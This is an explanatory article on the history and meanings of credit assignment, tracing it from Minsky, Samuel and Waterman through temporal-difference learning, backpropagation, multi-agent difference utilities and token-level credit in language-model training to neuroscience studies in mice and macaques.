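# Credit assignment: the history and meanings of the term

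## What problem did Minsky name in 1961, and how was it later divided?

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which decisions or components contributed to an outcome, so that learning can change the right ones. The phrase comes from artificial intelligence research of around 1960, where it described an obstacle to engineering programs that learned from success and failure. Researchers now also use it when discussing reinforcement learning, neural networks, teams of cooperating programs and the brain. Since 2022 it has also appeared in shard theory, a proposal about how people and AI systems come to care about things.

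Suppose a chess program plays forty moves and loses. The mistake may have been the last move, or it may have been a pawn push on move twelve that looked harmless but exposed the king much later. Most of the other moves were probably fine, so a learning procedure that discouraged all forty would damage good habits along with the bad one. Even after finding the bad move, the procedure must work out which part of the program preferred it and should change. That might be the rule that scores king safety or the one that decides how far to look ahead.

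A computer scientist today would describe such a program in terms of reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from a reward, without being shown the right action. The reward is a number that measures how good an outcome was, such as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The learner chooses an action in each situation using a rule called the policy. In many current systems a neural network computes the policy, and the system learns by changing the network's weights, the adjustable numbers on its connections. One reward arrives at the end of the game, and the learning algorithm has to turn it into a change in each weight.

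### One result, a million decisions

Marvin Minsky named the credit-assignment problem in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), in a subsection on learning titled "The Basic Credit-Assignment Problem for Complex Reinforcement Learning Systems". Melanie Mitchell, in *Symbols versus Cybernetics*, calls the paper a status report on artificial intelligence, four years after the 1956 Dartmouth meeting that established it as a separate discipline.

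Earlier in the paper Minsky describes a case so simple that the problem does not arise. An animal at a fork turns right with probability *p*. A trainer who wants right turns rewards each one, and the reward moves *p* a fixed fraction of the way towards 1:

*p*ₙ₊₁ = θ*p*ₙ + (1 − θ), where θ lies between 0 and 1.

Negative reinforcement moves *p* the same fraction of the way towards 0, so that *p*ₙ₊₁ = θ*p*ₙ. With θ at 0.9 and *p* at 0.5, one reward raises *p* to 0.55 and a second raises it to 0.595. The trainer needs to recognise success but doesn't need to know how to solve the problem. This method works because only one decision comes before each reward, so it is clear which tendency to strengthen.

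In chess or checkers success is just as definite, but the win or loss comes after what Minsky calls "a vast number of internal decisions". He quotes Allen Newell, who had written about a chess-playing machine in 1955 and thought it "extremely doubtful" that a bare win, loss or draw contains enough information for learning "over available time scales". Arithmetic supports Newell, since a result with three possible values carries at most log₂ 3 bits of information, about 1.6, however long the game lasted. But his doubt is about speed, and it leaves open that a machine able to play far more games might learn from results alone.

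The obvious shortcut is to share the credit equally. Minsky asks whether, in a task that involves a million decisions, each could receive a millionth of the credit. This can work if the decisions act independently and their contributions add up. A good decision will then turn up in wins slightly more often than in losses, whatever the other decisions are, and over many games the tiny rewards will accumulate in its favour. Minsky puts Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early neural network, among the machines for which equal shares work, and adds that the problem-solving ability of such machines is "correspondingly weak".

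Chess decisions depend on one another. A bishop sacrifice may win if the queen follows it up and lose otherwise, so its average worth shifts as learning changes the program's later moves. Minsky expected "fantastic" running times for decisions in hierarchies if the learning steps were small enough to make convergence likely.

Minsky adopted Newell's solution, which was to define success "in some rich local sense". The program breaks its problem into goals and subgoals. When it achieves a goal, it reinforces the rules that proposed the subgoals leading there, and when it fails, it inhibits those rules. It can also assign credit for a guess about the opponent's reply, since the opponent's actual move tests the guess at once. One game then yields many small results instead of one large one, and the amount of usable information grows with the number of mechanisms in the machine.

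Minsky also wanted trainers to order the problems they set by difficulty. The machine must be able to solve the first in reasonable time with whatever it has at the start, and the next by fairly simple combinations of the methods it developed on the first. The only alternatives he saw were to build in advanced abilities from the beginning or to search on the scale of organic evolution. Both proposals leave much of the work to people, who must pick subgoals that actually lead towards winning and know which problems are easy. Minsky suggested in a note, however, that a machine whose faculties matured slowly might select a reasonable training sequence for itself.

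Minsky also sketched a device, which he labelled U, that might let a machine produce its own intermediate rewards. The device learns which signals from the environment have regularly preceded a reward, then issues its own reward whenever one of them appears. It learns by association, like Pavlov's dogs, rather than by trial and error. For example, a word of encouragement that has often preceded a reward comes to work as a reward itself. If these learned rewards can in turn make other signals rewarding, the machine may be able to handle chains of subproblems and eventually do without its trainer.

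The chain is also a feedback loop, and Minsky noted that something would have to stabilise it. With so much autonomy, he warned, "the values of the system may drift" to a "nonadaptive" condition. By "values" he meant the device's learned judgments of which situations are good or bad, which are close to what reinforcement learning now calls value estimates, or predictions of future reward from a given situation. The warning takes up half a sentence, and Minsky does not explain in the paper how a machine would come to care about anything.

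### Friedberg's program-writing machine

Minsky's main example of failure is a program by R. M. Friedberg that tried to learn to write other programs. It generated a random list of 64 instructions for a very simple simulated computer. The computer ran the list, and the program recorded whether the list had done its assigned job, such as computing the AND of two stored bits (1 if both are 1, otherwise 0) and putting the answer in a particular place. Each success raised the chance that the same instructions would appear in the same locations on later trials. The program did learn some extremely simple tasks, but it took about 1,000 times longer than pure chance would have.

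Part of the explanation is how Friedberg's machine searched. It changed one instruction at a time, and a small change to a program usually makes either no difference or an enormous one. Minsky called this the "Mesa Phenomenon", after the flat-topped hills, because a searcher taking small steps on a mesa cannot tell which way is up. Random search tries a completely new program on every trial, whereas a machine that alters single instructions can spend a long time testing near-copies of a program that does not work.

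In *A Learning Machine* (1959), Friedberg, Dunham and North modified the generator and the rules of reinforcement, and in some runs started the machine with a few useful instructions. These changes improved its performance to only a little worse than chance. They also found that machines with the scoring mechanism generally did better than machines without it, and concluded that such a mechanism could be the basis of a learning machine. Minsky disagreed. He argued that each change could have helped just by making the search take larger and more random steps, which would naturally bring its performance closer to chance. This seems a fair reply to the overall improvement, but less clearly a reply to the comparison between machines with and without scoring. Even so, that comparison is weak support for any theory of learning, because the machines with scoring still did worse than chance.

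Minsky himself thought the system gave credit to the wrong units. An instruction that fetches a bit from storage is useful only if a later instruction combines that bit with another, so rewarding the fetch alone rewards something that has no merit of its own. Credit for a working program belongs to functional groups of instructions, such as subroutines, and because these groups operate in hierarchies, Minsky saw no reason to expect that rewarding single instructions would work well. He pointed out that Friedberg and colleagues had some real success at the end of their second paper, when they split a problem into parts and solved the parts in order. That demonstration used no reinforcement, so it supports breaking problems up but does not show that rewarding the right group of instructions would have taught the machine anything.

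### How much of this was new?

Newell had stated the problem six years before Minsky named it, as Minsky acknowledges. Arthur Samuel had already used nearly the same phrase in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), and in a note Minsky refers the reader to Samuel's discussion of assigning credit.

Samuel's program scored a board position by adding up terms, such as control of the centre, each multiplied by an adjustable coefficient. It then compared the score it had saved for an earlier position with the score it reached by looking ahead from the current one, a difference Samuel called delta. A positive delta suggested that the earlier score had been too low, and that the terms that had raised it deserved more weight. The program could therefore learn at each move, without waiting for the end of the game.

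Samuel had the program ignore any delta below a set minimum so that small fluctuations would not upset the coefficients. Because spectacular moves produce larger deltas than the quiet moves that prepare for them, this caused a "misassignment of credit" to the positions just before the spectacular moves, when the credit "rightfully belonged to earlier board positions" in which the program had made its preparations. In response, Samuel let the span between the two positions grow until delta passed the minimum, and only then corrected the coefficients, using the terms from the earlier position. He conceded that this could assign credit to positions that were too early, and that nobody had found a precise way to ensure "the correct assignment of credit". The program learned much more steadily after this and three other changes, but Samuel made them together, so his results do not show how much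 this one contributed.

Samuel's paper appeared in July 1959, eighteen months before Minsky's. Minsky added the term "credit assignment" and, more importantly, showed that the problem was more general. Samuel had treated misplaced credit as one of several defects to fix in a checkers program, while Minsky saw the same difficulty in chess, program-writing and neural networks. He complained that the people building neural networks did not "feel the urgency of this problem".

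Later citations give different dates for Minsky's paper. The journal received the manuscript on 24 October 1960 and printed it in January 1961, which is perhaps why Mitchell calls it a 1960 paper. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman reprinted it in their anthology *Computers and Thought* in 1963, and writers who used the anthology cite that year. A retyped version shortens the heading of the credit-assignment section to "The Credit-Assignment Problem for Learning Systems", but the text below it is nearly the same.

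### First the move, then the parts

Minsky's "internal decisions" could be moves in a game or instructions in a program, and he did not separate the two. Donald Waterman separated them in *Machine Learning of Heuristics* (1968). He was writing a program to learn the betting decisions in draw poker, and described its task as a "2-level credit-assignment problem", with one level inside the other.

At the outer level, the program evaluates a sequence of decisions and divides the credit or blame among them. Waterman observed that the individual decisions in a long sequence are hard to judge, even though the sequence as a whole is fairly easy to judge. One or two key errors can ruin otherwise good play, and a winning sequence may contain poor decisions that happened not to matter. At the inner level, the program divides the credit or blame for a single decision among the heuristics, or rules of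 thumb, that produced it. Waterman thought the inner level was possibly the harder of the two because heuristics are often entangled.

His own program was designed to avoid much of this problem. It kept its heuristics as an ordered list of rules, each pairing a type of situation with an action, and followed the first rule that matched. After a poor bet, it could immediately find the responsible rule, then change it or put a better one above it. It left the rules behind acceptable bets alone. The version that learned without a trainer also judged each decision separately, using the opponent's reply and a set of logical statements about poker, so it never had to divide blame among a long sequence of decisions. This approach requires a programmer who can write down the logic of the game, and a system in which one identifiable rule makes each decision, unlike a neural network.

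The terms "temporal" and "structural" credit assignment came later. In *Learning and Problem Solving with Multilayer Connectionist Systems* (1986), Charles Anderson credits them to Richard Sutton's dissertation, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (1984), and notes that Waterman had distinguished the two classes in 1970, in a publication that followed his 1968 dissertation. Sutton's title confirms that he used the first term. The evidence given here for the second is Anderson's account, and Anderson was well placed to know because he had worked with Sutton for years at the University of Massachusetts.

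Temporal credit assignment divides credit for an outcome among the actions taken before it. Structural credit assignment divides credit for an action among the internal parts that produced it. Anderson explains both with a chess game. The result arrives after a long series of moves, and the temporal problem is to decide how much credit each move deserves. The structural problem is then to divide a move's credit among the many parts of the learning system that may have helped choose it.

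The two problems can also occur separately. If a teacher corrects every output of a neural network immediately, there is no temporal problem. The structural problem remains, because the teacher knows what the output should have been but generally doesn't know what the hidden units, those between input and output, should have done. Anderson adds that a change in one layer can strengthen, cancel or reverse the effect of a change in another. Backpropagation, which computes how each weight affects the error by working backwards from the output, was then a very recent answer.

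An experiment with a cart and a pole comes close to the opposite case. The learner pushes a cart left or right along a short track and tries to balance a pole hinged to its top. The reward is 0 until the pole tips too far or the cart hits the end of the track, and then it is −1. In 1983 Andrew Barto, Sutton and Anderson divided the possible states of the cart and pole into 162 regions and gave the learner what was in effect a table with one entry for each. The temporal problem was severe, because the push that caused a fall might have come well before it, but there was little structure to divide credit among, because the entry for the current region determined the push. To handle the delay they used an algorithm of Sutton's that learns to predict future reward. It generalised Samuel's method and was an early member of the family now known as temporal-difference learning. Anderson then replaced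 the table with neural networks that took the raw measurements as input. Networks with one layer never found a solution, but networks with two layers did. For these the learning algorithm had to solve both problems, since each push now depended on hidden units as well as on the output.

Recent work keeps the distinction between structural and temporal credit assignment but does not always cover both. Arash Tavakoli, in *On structural and temporal credit assignment in reinforcement learning* (2021), defines the two almost exactly as Anderson does and treats them as subproblems of a single credit assignment problem. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), uses "the Credit Assignment Problem" for only the temporal problem of associating actions with their long-term consequences, and traces it to Minsky's paper. That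 attribution fits Minsky's chess example. It fits Friedberg's machine much less well, because that system assigned credit to 64 locations in a program's memory, and Minsky's complaint was that it had divided the program into the wrong parts.

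## How is credit calculated over time, inside a network and among agents?

Temporal-difference learning turns the method of Samuel's checkers program into a general rule for correcting value estimates, or predictions of future reward.

*Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) explains temporal-difference learning with a weather forecaster who estimates the chance of rain on Saturday every day. She says 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. A conventional learning method waits until Saturday and then compares each forecast with the weather. A temporal-difference method raises its forecast for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's forecast comes in.

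### Credit that moves backwards

In reinforcement learning, the simplest version of the rule is:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here *s* is the situation, or state, the learner has just left, *s*′ is the state it has reached, and *r* is the reward it received on the way. V(s) is the estimated value of *s*. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves, and the discount factor γ sets how much a later reward counts compared with an immediate one. Both lie between 0 and 1. The quantity in square brackets is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the old prediction and a slightly better-informed one.

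Suppose a learner always passes through states A, B and C and then receives a reward of 1. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 1, and start all the estimates at 0.

| After run | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

On the first run only C's estimate changes, because only C comes directly before the reward. On the second run B's estimate moves halfway towards C's, which is 0.5, and on the third A's moves halfway towards B's, which is 0.25. Credit has now reached the start, although the learner never compared A's estimate with the reward itself.

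Moving credit back one state per run is slow if a game lasts forty moves. Sutton's more general method, TD(λ), also corrects earlier predictions at every step, multiplying the correction by λ for each step further back. With λ at 0.5, the first run alone would give A, B and C estimates of 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5. With λ at 1, every earlier prediction gets the full correction, and over a whole sequence the changes can match those of a method that waits for the outcome.

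Learning from an estimate can work better than learning from the actual result. Sutton gives the example of a game in which the player reaches an unfamiliar position, then a position that long experience has shown to lose 90% of the time, and then happens to win. A method that learns only from the result rates the unfamiliar position as good, whereas a temporal-difference method rates it as bad because it led to the familiar losing position. The second rating is probably right, since the win was a fluke. This works only if the estimate for the familiar position is reasonably accurate, which it may not be early in training.

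The rule also uses closeness in time as a stand-in for cause. Pignatelli and colleagues describe a test in which the learner must pick up a key, spend a while collecting apples for small rewards, and then open a door with the key. Picking up the key matters most, but the apple rewards add noise, and a discount factor below 1 shrinks the door's reward at every step back to the key.

### Working backwards through a network

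In the chain above, each state had its own estimate to correct. In a neural network, many weights combine to produce each output, so the learning algorithm has to divide the error among them. Backpropagation does this with the chain rule of calculus.

Suppose a network has one input, one hidden unit and one output, and computes y = w₂·w₁·x. If x = 1, w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 0.4, the hidden unit outputs 0.5 and the network outputs 0.2. If the target is 1 and the error is defined as ½(y − 1)², the error is 0.32.

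The backward pass starts at the output, where the error changes at a rate of y − 1 = −0.8 as y rises. The weight w₂ multiplies the hidden unit's output of 0.5, so its gradient is −0.8 × 0.5 = −0.4. The hidden unit affects the error only through w₂, so the algorithm multiplies −0.8 by the value of w₂, 0.4, to get −0.32. Since x is 1, that is also the gradient for w₁. Both gradients are negative, so raising either weight would reduce the error. The algorithm multiplies each gradient by a step size, here 0.5, and subtracts the result from the weight. This moves w₁ to 0.66 and w₂ to 0.6, and the output rises from 0.2 to 0.396.

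The credit for w₁ depends on w₂. If w₂ had been −0.4, the same calculation would have led to a decrease in w₁. This is the difficulty Anderson described, and backpropagation handles it by using the later weights to calculate credit for the earlier ones. In a larger network, each hidden unit adds up the error signals that come back along its outgoing connections, and one backward pass yields the gradient for every weight.

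Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) made back-propagation famous with small demonstrations in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*. In one, a network learned to tell whether a row of six binary inputs was symmetrical about its centre. No single input indicates whether the row is symmetrical, so the network needed hidden units. After 1,425 passes through the 64 possible patterns, it had found a solution that used only two. The paper never uses the phrase "credit assignment", but it describes the problem when it states that the procedure "must decide under what circumstances the hidden units should be active".

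Later writers called this "credit assignment". Schmidhuber (2014), in *Deep Learning in Neural Networks*, equates learning in a network with credit assignment, and defines a credit assignment path as a chain of possibly causal links between events, such as the activity of an input, a hidden unit and an output. The depth of a path is the number of events that follow its first adjustable link. In the example above, the path from x to y has a depth of 2, and freezing w₁ would reduce it to 1. Schmidhuber uses depth to separate shallow from deep learning, but he found that experts did not agree on the depth at which deep learning begins, so he just called anything deeper than 10 "very deep".

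These paths can also run through time. Rumelhart and colleagues had pointed out that a network that feeds its activity back into itself is equivalent to a layered network with one layer for each time step, so backpropagation can assign credit to earlier moments as well as earlier layers. It cannot ordinarily carry credit through the outside world, because the derivatives of the world's responses, such as a chess opponent's moves, are unknown. Schmidhuber describes a way around this, in which part of the network first learns to predict the world and the backward pass then runs through that part instead.

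### Taking one agent away

In research on teams of agents, "structural" often has another meaning. Agogino and Tumer's *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment Problems* uses it for the problem of working out what one agent contributed to a joint result. In robotic soccer, for example, the whole team wins or loses, but the learning algorithm has to judge each player.

Giving every agent the team's score as its reward points them all in the right direction, but in a large team one agent's choices hardly move the score, and everyone else's choices drown them out. The difference utility is a cleaner signal:

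Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z without agent i's part)

G is the team's score and z is the combined action of all the agents. Agent i cannot affect the second term, so it can raise its own utility only by raising the team's score. The subtraction also removes much of the noise from the other agents.

Credits calculated this way may not add up to the team's reward. If two robots must lift a box together to earn one point, removing either loses the point, so each receives a credit of 1, for a total of 2. If two robots photograph the same rock and one photograph would have earned the point, removing either changes nothing, so both receive 0. Zero credit is useful for teaching a redundant robot to do something else, but it leaves the point credited to no one. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the team could have assembled, and gives each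 robot half a point in both cases.

Removing a weight can also assign credit differently from the gradient. In the two-weight network, setting either weight to 0 makes the output 0 and raises the error from 0.32 to 0.5, so this test gives the weights equal credit. Backpropagation gave them gradients of magnitude 0.32 and 0.4 because it measures the effect of a small change in each weight.

Agogino and Tumer argue that credit assignment over time can be recast as credit assignment among agents. They place a decision-maker, which they call a node, at every state. Each node picks one action before the run begins, and the original agent carries out the choice of whichever node it reaches. To remove a node, they replace its action with a null action that ends the run with no further reward. In the chain A, B, C, removing B's node stops the agent at B and loses the reward of 1, so the node's difference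 utility is 1 − 0 = 1.

In general the rewards before the node cancel out, and the difference equals the sum of the rewards the agent earned from that point on. Monte Carlo estimation gives an action the same credit, waiting until the run ends and then adding up the later rewards. If the node has to learn before the run ends, it can use an estimate of those rewards instead. The calculation then becomes Q-learning, a temporal-difference method that keeps an estimate for each action in each state.

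The recasting works, but it depends heavily on the null action. In the chain, all three nodes receive the full credit of 1, even if every other action available to them would have led to the same reward. Comparing the chosen action with another available action would measure something different, and often more useful. Agogino and Tumer accept that the null action could be defined differently.

### One update, both kinds of credit

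A neural network that learns from reward has to divide credit among its actions and also among its weights. The policy-gradient update does both:

change in weights ∝ Σₜ Aₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

The sum is over the actions in one run. π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the policy gave the action it took at time t, and ∇ log π is the gradient of that probability's logarithm, with one number for each weight. Aₜ is the advantage, which measures how much better things went than the learner could have expected at that point. The advantage assigns temporal credit by setting the sign and size of the update for each action, and the gradient assigns structural credit by distributing that update over the weights.

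The small network can serve as a policy if an S-shaped logistic function converts its output into the probability of turning right. An output of 0.2 gives a probability of about 0.55. If the learner turns right, the gradient of the log-probability is about 0.18 for w₁ and 0.225 for w₂. An advantage of +1 raises both weights in those proportions and makes a right turn more likely next time, while an advantage of −1 lowers them by the same amounts. Backpropagation computes the two gradients without a derivative of the reward, because the reward enters only as a multiplier.

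In REINFORCE, the simplest version, the multiplier is the total reward that came after the action. In a chess game with one reward at the end and no discounting, all forty moves get the same multiplier. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derive the usual refinement, which subtracts a baseline such as the value estimate for the current state. This makes the updates less noisy without biasing them, because the probabilities of all the actions add up to 1 and cannot all rise together. A temporal-difference error can also serve as the multiplier. On a fourth run through A, B and C, the errors would be 0.375, 0.375 and 0.125. Once the estimates had all reached 1, the reward would be fully expected, so the errors would be 0 and no action would get credit.

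### Every token alike

A language model writes its answer one token, or word fragment, at a time, so each token is an action and the model is the policy. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model, samples several answers to the same question and gives each one a reward. It then subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

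If a model gives four answers and only the first is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is about 0.433. The correct answer's credit is (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong answer gets about −0.58. Software that uses the sample formula for the standard deviation gives 1.5 and −0.5 instead. When the reward depends only on the outcome, every token in an answer receives that answer's credit, so in the correct answer the tokens in the key deduction and those in "let us begin" all get 1.73. If all four answers are right, or all four wrong, every credit is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

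Mishra and colleagues prove that the credit is uniform across tokens, but their description of this as a "fundamental credit assignment failure" seems too strong. The uniformity comes partly from a choice of baseline. GRPO estimates the expected reward only once, at the start of the answer. A method that re-estimated it along the way would give different tokens different credit for the same final reward. Equal credit also doesn't teach the model the wrong thing on average, since a stock phrase that appears equally often in right and wrong answers is pushed up about as much as down. It does make learning slow, which was Minsky's main objection to equal shares in 1961.

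How slow depends on the length of the run. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit in language-model training, gives about 500 tokens for an answer to a school-level maths problem and more than 30,000 for some competition problems. Agents that use tools have much longer runs, which averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task in one software-engineering set-up. In a run that long, one wrong command near the start causes dozens of sensible later steps to receive the same penalty as the mistake.

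### Looking for the step that mattered

An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), is designed to give different tokens different credit. It trains a second network to estimate the value of an unfinished answer. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) tested such networks on mathematical reasoning and found that they barely beat chance at ranking alternative next steps. That would explain why GRPO lost so little by dropping the second network.

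VinePPO instead stops at each step of an answer, has the model finish it several times from there, and uses the share of correct endings as the value estimate. If two in ten continuations succeed from just before a step and eight in ten succeed from just after it, the step gets a credit of 0.6. Most steps got almost none. On two sets of maths problems, VinePPO beat both PPO and GRPO, and it reached the other methods' best results in as little as a third of the time, even counting the time spent on the extra continuations. Because VinePPO changes only PPO's advantage calculation, the comparison with PPO is good evidence that the improvement came from better credit assignment.

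Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, assigned credit to individual tokens. They blanked out one token at a time, measured how much the model's final answer shifted, and moved credit towards the tokens that shifted it most, keeping total credit the same. With Qwen2.5-7B, the average score on five maths benchmarks rose from 51.3 under plain GRPO to 53.7. With a version of the model specialised for maths, it rose from 57.3 to 59.5.

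They also tried giving tokens random weights, and the first model scored 51.1. So the gain came from choosing the right tokens, as they had hoped. But the result is also a little disappointing, because random weights did almost as well as GRPO's equal weights, and choosing the weights carefully added only about two points. The answers were at most 1,024 tokens long, and the benefit may well be larger on long tasks.

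*Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) instead proposes giving smaller weights to the tokens with the greatest counterfactual sensitivity. The two papers may measure sensitivity differently, but their conflicting rules suggest that the field does not agree on what credit is. *Skip-Connected Policy Optimization for Implicit Advantage* (2026) warns that over long training the instability of fine-grained credit may outweigh its benefits.

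For agents, some methods now divide credit in two stages, much as Waterman did for poker. *VETTA* (2026) gives an example in which a model in a simulated household had to look at a book under a desk lamp. The model went to the desk, picked up the book and switched on the lamp. The method gave these turns credits of 1.494, 2.348 and 1.875, then adjusted the credit of each word within a turn. In the command to pick up the book, "take" gained 0.180 and "from" lost 0.695, which still left "from" with a credit of about 1.65. The adjustments average zero over each turn, so a negative one means only that a word received less credit than the average for its turn.

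### What is credit a measure of?

All these methods produce numbers called credit, but the numbers measure different things. Pignatelli and colleagues tried to give the temporal methods a single definition. Their survey defines an assignment as any function that takes a context, an action and a goal and returns a measure of the action's influence on reaching that goal. The credit assignment problem is to learn such a function from limited experience. The definition covers value estimates for actions, advantages and several measures calculated backward from a known outcome.

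The definition is broad because it leaves open which measure of influence is the right one. Pignatelli and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical nature of credit "remains poorly understood and defined". They give the example of a task in which the first move determines the result. Every later move is optimal, since nothing the agent does can lower its reward, but none of those moves contributes to the result. A measure of how good an action is therefore does not always show how much the action affected the result. Their open questions include what properties a measure of credit must have and what it would mean for credit to be optimal.

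*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) is the most direct attempt at an answer since then. It defines credit as causal contribution, based on what the reward would have been if some of the actions in a particular run had been different and everything else had stayed the same. It then divides the total effect among the actions by Shapley value. Credit must be zero for actions that did not cause the outcome, nonzero for those that did, and larger for larger effects. The amount must also depend on how probable the baseline behaviour was.

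Their test case separates skill from luck. An agent that acts at random first chooses between two branches. Its last action decides whether the reward is 1 or 0 on the skill branch, while a coin toss decides on the luck branch. They argue that the first action deserves more credit when it leads to the skill branch and the reward is 1, and report that none of the prominent earlier methods gets the whole case right. The advantage correctly gives the last action no credit on the luck branch, but rates the two possible first actions equally. One could defend this equal rating, because an agent that keeps acting at random has an expected reward of exactly one half on either branch, and the skill branch is better only for an agent that can learn to use it.

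The new definition also needs a baseline policy to supply the alternative actions, and the credit changes with the baseline. Zhang argues that, across the field, a different reference action or a different policy for the steps that follow defines a different quantity, and that researchers should not merge these quantities into one number called "credit". On that view, the question Pignatelli and colleagues left open has no single answer, and researchers have to state what each method compares the action with.

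## What do neuroscientists mean by credit assignment?

Neuroscientists use "credit assignment" for two research questions. One is how a synapse, the connection between two neurons, changes in a way that improves what the whole brain does. The other is how an animal works out which of its choices earned a reward. The first resembles the structural problem and the second the temporal one, but answering one question may do little to answer the other.

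### Why backpropagation is hard in tissue

In the two-weight network, backpropagation needed the later weight to calculate the hidden unit's share of the error. A computer can look up that weight, but a neuron can't. The weight corresponds to the strength of a synapse at the far end of the neuron's axon, or output fibre, and nerve signals normally travel along an axon away from the cell body.

Stephen Grossberg named this the weight transport problem. Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016) explain in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* that chemical messages move back along axons, but far too slowly to carry the errors. Separate feedback neurons could carry them instead, but each feedback connection would have to match the strength of the corresponding forward connection throughout learning. Many brain areas connect in both directions, but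 neuroscientists doubt that the strengths match so exactly.

The brain could avoid all this by broadcasting one signal to every neuron, but learning would then slow down as the network grew, for much the same reason as with Minsky's equal shares. To learn quickly, a large network seems to need a separate signal for each neuron.

Lillicrap and colleagues showed that these separate signals do not depend on feedback connections that match the forward ones. Their method, feedback alignment, sends the error back through fixed random weights, and the forward weights gradually align with them.

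The two-weight network shows how this can happen. Suppose the feedback weight is −0.7, which has the wrong sign, and the step size is still 0.5. The first update lowers w₁ when it should raise it, and the output falls from 0.2 to 0.13. After four updates the output is −0.32. By then w₁ is well below zero, so the ordinary rule for w₂, which multiplies the error by the hidden unit's output, lowers w₂ too. On the fifth update w₂ turns negative, matching the sign of the feedback weight, so the feedback now moves w₁ in the right direction. Two updates later the output is 0.94, close to the target of 1.

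In a test on handwritten digits, feedback alignment reached an average error of 2.1%, against 2.4% for backpropagation. Its error was still only 2.4% after the researchers randomly removed half the forward and feedback connections. These simulations used simplified neurons. They show that forward and feedback connections don't have to match exactly, but they don't show that brains learn this way. A brain that did would still have to compute the errors and deliver them without disturbing the neurons' ordinary activity.

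One proposal for how a teaching signal reaches neurons relies on the shape of pyramidal neurons, a common cell type in the cortex. Forward input arrives mostly near the cell body, while feedback from other areas arrives at the far end of the cell's dendrites, the branches that receive input. A teaching signal in the far dendrites would therefore stay separate from the forward input. Guerguiev, Lillicrap and Richards (2017), in *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites*, built a model network this way and reported that its weight changes resembled those of backpropagation.

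### Opposite signals in the dendrites of mice

Testing the proposal in an animal is difficult because nobody knows how much credit a given neuron deserves. Mark Harnett's laboratory at MIT avoided this problem by building a task in which the researchers chose what each neuron contributed. *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* (Francioni, Tang and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of a study that *Nature* published in February 2026, describes how the researchers trained six mice on the task.

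The researchers held each mouse's head still under a microscope and picked 8 or 10 neurons in its retrosplenial cortex, an area towards the back of the brain. They randomly divided the neurons into two equal groups. Activity in the "helping" group turned a striped image on a screen towards horizontal, and activity in the "opposing" group turned it away. A mouse that got the stripes to horizontal within 28 seconds received sugar water. The researchers set the target so that mice would succeed half the time by chance, and by days 9 to 14 the mice were succeeding in 80% of trials. Activity in the opposing neurons had dropped, while activity in the helping neurons had stayed about the same.

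The researchers then compared the activity in each neuron's far dendrites with the activity near its cell body. The dendritic signals were relatively stronger in the helping neurons than in the opposing ones while the stripes were turning towards the target, and relatively weaker while they were turning away. A single broadcast signal would have affected both groups in the same way. The difference was small, about 0.15 of a standard deviation, but it appeared in all six mice and persisted when the researchers included only neurons whose cell bodies were equally active in both conditions.

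To find out whether learning needed these signals, Francioni and colleagues used light to switch on inhibitory neurons that dampen the far dendrites. The opposite signals disappeared, and the mice succeeded in only 56% of trials on days 9 to 14, which was not reliably better than chance. But the light also reduced the rate of activity at the cell bodies by almost 80%. The researchers recalibrated the target with the light on so the mice could still earn rewards, but such a large loss of activity might impair learning by itself.

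In an MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences account of the study, Harnett calls it the first biological evidence that the cortex learns from neuron-specific signals. The recordings support the existence of such signals somewhat more firmly than the light experiment supports their role in learning.

Neither result establishes that the brain runs backpropagation. The dendritic signals depended on whether the error was growing or shrinking, while in classical backpropagation they would depend on the error itself. Francioni and colleagues say their results could fit target propagation, in which each neuron receives a target for its own activity instead of a share of the error. They do not yet know where the signals come from or whether errors pass from one layer to the next. They measured the neurons' activity but not the strength of their synapses, so the signals may have changed that activity from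 moment to moment without producing any learning.

### Rewards credited to the wrong choice

Research on choices usually starts from behaviour. Walton, Behrens and colleagues (2010), in *Separable Learning Systems in the Macaque Brain*, tested six macaque monkeys on a task with three new pictures in each session. Each picture had its own chance of producing a reward when touched. These chances drifted over 300 trials, and about halfway through, a different picture became the most likely to produce a reward. Surgeons then removed part of the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, from three of the monkeys, and all six did the task again.

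The three monkeys with lesions could still find the best picture at the start of a session, but they struggled once a different picture became the best. They changed their choice more often than before surgery, by a factor of 1.6 to 4.7 depending on the schedule, which is evidence against an older explanation that such animals cannot give up a habit.

After surgery, the three monkeys with lesions still learned from rewards, but they credited whatever they had chosen at around the same time. Before surgery, when a monkey had picked picture A several times and then got a reward for trying B, the reward made it less likely to go back to A. After surgery, the same reward made the monkeys with lesions more likely to go back to A, and the effect grew with the number of times they had just picked A. Credit also spread to later choices, so a reward for A made them more likely to stay with B if they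 tried it next. A third picture, C, which they had not chosen recently, gained no credit. TD(λ) also spreads credit over neighbouring events, but only backwards in time.

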